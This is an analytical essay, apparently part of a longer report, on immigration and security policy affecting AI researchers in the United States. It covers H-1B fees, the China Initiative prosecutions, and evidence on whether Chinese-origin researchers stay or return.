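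The strongest objection to Ma's claim is that a fee could help the best researchers. Under the lottery, a brilliant researcher has had roughly a one-in-four chance of being selected, or one in seven by some estimates. The administration justified extending the fee by pointing to a drop in applications from large outsourcing companies, which Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump Extends $100,000 H-1B Visa Fee For Another Year* (2026) puts at 92%. If those companies withdraw, other applicants have better odds. A laboratory that wants a particular researcher might happily pay $100,000 if selection were nearly certain.

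This is a good argument for using price instead of chance, but a fee favours employers with money, who don't always have the best researchers. It would also add to the disadvantage start-ups already face from green card queues. The administration's proposal to favour higher wages in the lottery is flawed because it ranks applicants by their pay relative to others in the same occupation. In Kraus's example, a well-paid event planner could come ahead of an early-career AI engineer. Kraus cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, another think tank, that the median salary of H-1B recipients would rise by only 3% under the proposal. Selecting by absolute salary, or creating a separate category for researchers, would serve the stated aim better.

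### Whether competitors gain

China has tried to take advantage. Over the past two years it has introduced a visa for foreign scientists and offered lucrative research grants, according to The New York Times' *In race with US, China struggles to recruit foreign AI researchers* (2026). It has had little success so far, since almost everyone in the Carnegie Endowment count who works in China also earned their first degree there. IANS concludes that China has become much better at keeping its own researchers but still struggles to attract foreign ones.

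According to the same report, Damien Ma said that the share of Chinese-origin researchers working in the United States had risen since 2022, despite the tensions. Taken literally, this contradicts his study, in which a growing majority of them work in China. He probably meant that Chinese-origin researchers make up a larger part of the American workforce.

For researchers from the rest of the world, then, "into the arms of competitors" is mostly wrong if the competitor is China. Ma's wording also covers other countries, and some of them do benefit. Canada attracted nearly 40,000 foreign-born graduates of American universities between 2017 and 2021, and Britain has created a visa for graduates of leading universities abroad, including 20 in the United States, as Wang and Turner Lee report. America loses a researcher in such a move, but China's total does not grow, and a researcher in Toronto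 or London can still work with American colleagues or for an American company.

Some of those who return to India stay with American employers. Multinational companies' 125 largest offices there hired about 2,800 technology professionals who had returned from the United States in a year, according to *Trump's H-1B crackdown is starting to drive tech talent back to India*. The Tracker counts researchers by where their employer is headquartered, so an AI researcher who moved from California to an American company's laboratory in Bengaluru would still have added to America's share.

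## Chinese-origin researchers, US–China tension and the China Initiative

Ma's fifth premise is that America should stay open even to researchers from China, its main rival. In her April 2019 essay for MacroPolo, she argued that this openness supports America's lead over China. In later remarks to MIT Technology Review, she said it benefits both countries by building up their AI ecosystems.

Someone can want both America to win and science to advance, as long as the movement of researchers between America and China favours America. If it adds eight researchers to America and two to China, both countries gain and the American lead grows, so the same policy serves both aims. If it added two to America and eight to China, only people who want science to advance would still have a reason to support it. Ma did not say which side she would take in that case. Researchers who move between the two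 countries still mostly end up in America, so the question is not yet pressing.

There is less evidence for Ma's hope that the movement of researchers would help the two countries agree on AI ethics. It is much harder to show that joint papers lead to common standards than to count them, and Ma gave no example. The Quincy Institute's *Competition for US–China Talent Advantage and the US National Interest* notes that China modelled its main science-funding body on America's National Science Foundation. This is only a loose precedent, because copying an institution is different from agreeing with a rival to limit a technology.

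### The China Initiative and its collapsed cases

The Justice Department launched the China Initiative on 1 November 2018 to stop Chinese economic espionage. Lewis's *Criminalizing China* quotes Attorney General Jeff Sessions as saying, "Enough is enough." Ma is not known to have commented on the programme, but her colleague Matt Sheehan touched on it in MacroPolo's May 2019 charts. He wrote that "sometimes mistaken prosecutions" of Chinese-born scientists, along with visa restrictions and hostile rhetoric, were just beginning to affect where AI researchers went. He left open whether this would protect or damage America's advantage. The Initiative is therefore a test of Ma's premise, though she did not predict it.

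Some China Initiative prosecutions were for clear economic espionage and technology theft and ended in guilty verdicts, according to Axios' *DOJ’s China Initiative under scrutiny as cases fall apart*. Prosecutors also indicted nearly two dozen academics, but the great majority were charged over errors on government paperwork or alleged false statements to investigators, according to Law360's *'Overheated'*. Scientists who apply for federal grants have to disclose their other funding and positions, and prosecutors charged some who had left out a tie to a Chinese institution.

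Many of these cases failed. Federal agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), in January 2021. His laboratory closed and his research group dispersed, and a year later prosecutors dropped every charge. Anming Hu, a professor in Knoxville, was the first academic to go to trial, according to The China Project's *Inside the DOJ’s China Initiative with the MIT Technology Review*. The jury deadlocked, and the judge acquitted him before a retrial. Law360 found more dismissals than convictions. The Justice Department abruptly dropped one group of cases in which documents showed that some people inside the government had doubted whether the scientists had broken the law.

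Some academics were guilty, such as the Harvard chemist Charles Lieber, whom a jury convicted of lying to the FBI about his ties to China and failing to report income from a Chinese university on his tax returns. But by September 2021 the programme had led to only 12 prosecutions of people at academic institutions and four convictions, according to Justice Department figures in the Los Angeles Times' *Why Trump’s anti-spy ‘China Initiative’ is unraveling* (2021). Law360's higher total probably reflects a later date or a broader definition.

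An MIT Technology Review investigation found that nearly 90% of those charged were of Chinese heritage (cited in Lim, 2024, *Washington’s scrutiny of Chinese and Chinese American scientists is hurting their productivity*). This does not prove bias, since a programme against Chinese espionage would probably charge many people with family ties to China. The failed cases are better evidence that prosecutors went too far.

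The Biden administration ended the Initiative in February 2022. Matthew Olsen, who headed the Justice Department's National Security Division, announced the decision in a speech, *Countering Nation-State Threats* (Olsen, 2022). He defended the department's motives but said that grouping the cases under one name had created "a harmful perception" that it applied a lower standard to people with ties to China. He promised that his staff would check academic cases for intent, for whether the omission mattered and for a link to national or economic security. Where the evidence fell short, he said, a civil or administrative penalty might be enough.

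Some members of Congress called for the programme's return in July 2025, according to a report carried by ABC 17 News. Robert Fisher, a former federal prosecutor now at a private law firm, believes it is already back in practice. *‘China Initiative 2.0’* (Seth, 2026) reports that he described a "large uptick" in investigations of researchers linked to China, though most had not led to charges. Fisher is well placed to notice such a change because he has clients under investigation, but he is not well placed to measure how large it is.

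### Departures and lost work across the sciences

The best-known evidence of damage is *Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2022), by researchers at Princeton, Harvard and MIT. They surveyed 1,304 academics of Chinese descent at American universities between December 2021 and March 2022. Of these, 72% did not feel safe as researchers and 61% had thought about leaving the country. Among those who had held federal grants, 45% wanted to avoid applying for them, mostly because they feared legal trouble over a mistake on a form.

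These figures are probably too high. An advocacy group founded in response to Chen's arrest distributed the survey through its members and Chinese-American professional associations, so worried people may have been more likely to answer. Xie and colleagues warn that the likely biases exaggerate the harm. Thinking about leaving also doesn't mean someone will leave, and 89% of respondents said they wanted to contribute to American leadership in science.

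To count actual moves, the team searched a database of scientific papers for authors with Chinese surnames who had first published from an American institution and later switched to a Chinese one. This is the source of the "at least 1,400" scientists who moved in 2021, a figure reported by Lo, in *At least 1,400 US-based ethnic Chinese scientists exited American institutions*. The yearly counts show how the number grew:

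| Year | Engineering and computer science | Maths and physical science | Life science | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 85 | 193 | 192 | 470 |
| 2015 | 110 | 279 | 294 | 683 |
| 2018 | 196 | 416 | 393 | 1,005 |
| 2021 | 298 | 639 | 478 | 1,415 |

The total rose by 45% from 2012 to 2015, 47% from 2015 to 2018 and 41% from 2018 to 2021. The increase was largest in absolute numbers after the Initiative began, which is the acceleration Xie and colleagues point to, but the growth rate did not rise. The pandemic may have hidden some of the Initiative's effect by making it harder to move. Still, these counts are weak evidence that the Initiative caused the departures. So is the 75% rise in departures to all countries after 2018 that Stanford SCCEI's *Reverse Brain Drain?* reports, because departures were already climbing quickly.

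The share of Chinese graduates who stay in the United States is even harder to connect with the Initiative. Stanford SCCEI's *China's Scientific Rise Is Increasingly Fueled by Scientists Coming Home* reports that more than 90% of the Chinese nationals who earned American science and engineering doctorates in the early 2000s were still in the country five years later. The Quincy Institute puts the share at 83% as of 2023 for those who graduated between 2017 and 2019. But Burke (2021), in *Trump-Era Policies Toward Chinese STEM Talent*, reports the same 83% for the graduates of 2011 to 2013, whose first five years were largely over when the Initiative began, so most of the decline seems to have come before it.

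Studies with a comparison group find clearer harm. Flynn, Glennon and colleagues (2024), in *Building a Wall Around Science*, used online CVs to compare students with Chinese names to other students before and after US–China relations began to worsen in 2016. By 2019, ethnically Chinese students had become 15% less likely to start a doctorate in the United States. Those who did start one became only 4% less likely to stay after graduating.

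Better universities in China could explain part of the first effect, since they would attract Chinese students more than others. They are unlikely to explain all of it, because the students who avoided America became more likely to go to other English-speaking countries, and the effect also appeared among ethnically Chinese students who were not from China. The effect also began before the Initiative, so the general hostility seems to have mattered as well as the prosecutions.

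Scrutiny also made some of those who stayed less productive. In 2018 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, began asking universities to investigate scientists who might have hidden foreign support. *The impact of US–China tensions on US science* (Jia, Roberts and colleagues, 2024) compared about 35,000 American life scientists who had collaborated with researchers in China to 78,000 who had collaborated only with researchers in other foreign countries. After 2018 the first group's output of papers in medicine and the life sciences fell by 2.1% relative to the second, and citations to those papers fell by 10.1%.

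The gap opened in 2019, so the pandemic cannot have started it. But the drop in citations may overstate the loss of good work. Flynn and colleagues found that scientists in China began to cite American papers less, which would reduce citations most for Americans with Chinese collaborators. Neither study covers AI researchers separately, and the NIH results may not apply to a field that depends far less on medical grants.

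### Why most AI researchers stayed

The direct evidence on AI comes from Sheehan and Zhuang's follow-up, which found that 87 of 100 Chinese-origin researchers were still at American institutions after six years. If these 100 were a random sample of a much larger group, the true share would be roughly between 79% and 92%. Even at the low end, most would have stayed through the Initiative, the pandemic and Donald Trump's return to office.

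Sheehan and Zhuang's group lost 13 people in six years, or a little over 2% a year, which is compatible with the rising departures in other fields. The number of people who leave can grow just because the pool has grown. For example, 1,000 departures from a pool of 50,000 scientists is 2%, and so is 1,400 from 70,000.

AI researchers also have unusual opportunities outside universities. Of the 87 who stayed, 41 worked for companies, where mistakes on federal grant forms are rarely a concern. Pay in Silicon Valley is often two or three times that at China's large technology companies, according to an expert on the Chinese economy quoted in Times Higher Education's *Top scientists lead growing exodus of Chinese academics from US* (2026). But industry jobs cannot be the whole explanation, because another 40 were professors.

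The stay rate does not measure how many people come. If 90% of students stay, America gains 90 researchers when 100 students arrive but only 54 when 60 arrive. Everyone in Sheehan and Zhuang's group had already chosen America by 2019, so the group could not include a student who decided in 2022 to do a doctorate in Beijing. Sheehan and Zhuang make this distinction themselves and see signs that America is attracting fewer Chinese researchers than before.

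The results of Flynn and colleagues are consistent with this, since tension reduced arrivals much more than it reduced staying. Future cohorts may also be less inclined to stay. ICAS's *Coming Home* describes a recent survey in which Chinese science and engineering students were roughly split between planning to stay and planning to return. ICAS contrasts this with a stay rate of 87% a decade earlier, but that figure covers new doctoral graduates, so part of the difference may come from comparing different groups.

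### The security case against openness

Those who favour restrictions argue that China's government uses American openness against the United States. Christopher Wray, then FBI director, warned that Beijing relied on "non-traditional collectors" of technology, including researchers and graduate students. He told Congress in 2021 that the bureau had about 2,000 open economic espionage cases with links to the Chinese government. ITIF's *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats* (2025) describes the recruitment schemes that worry officials most. One of these, the Thousand Talents Program of 2008, was meant to entice scientists working abroad to bring their research to China, and ITIF considers economic espionage a significant part of the program.

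On this view, undisclosed ties matter even when nobody has stolen anything. A scientist with a secret second employer may owe it results that American taxpayers paid for, and the funding agency cannot judge that risk if it does not know about the job. Supporters can also reply that the failed prosecutions show that spying is hard to prove, not that it is rare. That is fair, but it also limits what Wray's number can show, because an open investigation is only a suspicion. Most of the 2,000 investigations did not concern academics, and Xie and colleagues put the number of academic scientists openly investigated at about 150.

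Another objection, which doesn't depend on espionage, is that America may be training the people who build China's AI industry. Yang Zhilin earned his first degree at Tsinghua University and a doctorate at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh, where he was lead author of widely cited papers. He returned to China and in 2023 founded Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models and has raised more than a billion dollars. Nine others in Sheehan and Zhuang's group also returned. They included another founder, two leaders at large technology companies and five professors.

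Whether this outweighs the benefit depends on how much a returnee is worth. America kept 87 of the 100, and ten returned to China. Even if none of the 100 would have been useful to China without American training, the average returnee would need to be worth nearly nine times as much to China as each of the 87 is to America before openness weakened America's position relative to China. A founder like Yang might be worth that much, but probably not all ten are. Many of the 100 would also have become good researchers at home, which further weakens the case for exclusion.

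Researchers disagree about how much returnees take with them. The expert quoted by Times Higher Education worries most about tacit knowledge, such as a sense of which research questions are worth asking. In *Gao Huajian and the China Talent Returnee Question*, Hannas, Chang and Chou (2024) argue that the return of well-known scientists may hurt American interests less than many people think, a view they call contrarian.

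The Chinese company DeepSeek provides evidence for both sides. In June 2026, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart published a study for the Hoover Institution of the 356 researchers credited on DeepSeek's seven main papers. They traced the careers of 271, of whom 80 had been affiliated with an American institution at some point. These 80 were the most accomplished group, averaging 4,108 citations each, and most are now in China. Most of the 13 who had spent at least five years in the United States had gone back, and those who stayed longer were no more likely to remain.

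This supports the complaint that America trains its competitors. But 145 of the 271 (53.5%) had never had an affiliation outside China, and no American visa rule could have stopped them. If the 85 untraced authors are included, the share is between 41% and 65%. Johnston and Zegart conclude that America loses people it has trained and that China can now produce leading researchers without American training. Shutting out Chinese students would address the first problem only by giving up the training, and would probably make the second worse.

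The DeepSeek figures cannot show how often Chinese researchers leave America, because a study of a Chinese company's authors mostly covers people who chose to work in China. Suppose 1,000 Chinese researchers train in America and 130 return. A study of Chinese companies could find that nearly all their American-trained staff had returned, even though 87% of the original group had stayed in America. Sheehan and Zhuang started with researchers in America and tracked them over time, which is the right way to estimate a stay rate.

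### Screening instead of rules by nationality

Most defenders of openness accept that some of the risk is real. According to Brookings' *US security and immigration policies threaten its AI leadership*, a small number of Chinese students have spied for Beijing, but treating the whole group as suspect drives away people who have done nothing wrong. It adds that visa officers already screen applicants for such risks. The Quincy Institute proposes "smart openness," which would keep universities and basic research open by default and put tighter controls on clearly defined sensitive technologies.

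A proclamation of May 2020 barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with ties to any institution that supported China's "military-civil fusion", the policy of using civilian technology for military purposes. Having studied at one counted as a tie. Burke notes that nearly all major Chinese universities, and perhaps all, take part in this policy, so a strict reading of a rule meant to be targeted could have excluded most of the people Ma counted. The State Department had revoked only about 1,000 visas under the rule by autumn 2020, but applicants could not tell whether it covered them.

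The alternative is to judge each person by what they have done and what they would have access to. American law already treats showing a controlled technology to a foreign employee as an export that needs a licence. This protects the technology without keeping the person out of the country, but Burke reports that approval often took six to eight months.

For the researchers in Ma's data, controlling access makes more sense than a ban. Anyone in Beijing can read a NeurIPS paper, no matter who wrote it or where the author lives. The secrets worth protecting are companies' unpublished methods and models, and a company can restrict access to those for all its staff. Emily Weinstein, an analyst at CSET, made the related argument that the Justice Department should separate research-integrity cases from espionage cases, because combining them "does more harm than good".

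Screening also cannot identify someone whom an intelligence service will recruit or threaten years later. Olsen described Chinese agents putting pressure on people in America through their families. Screening would not have stopped Yang either, since going home to found a company is legal. If the worry is that America trains founders for its rival, America has to persuade more of them to stay, and a quicker route to a green card would help more with that than closer vetting.
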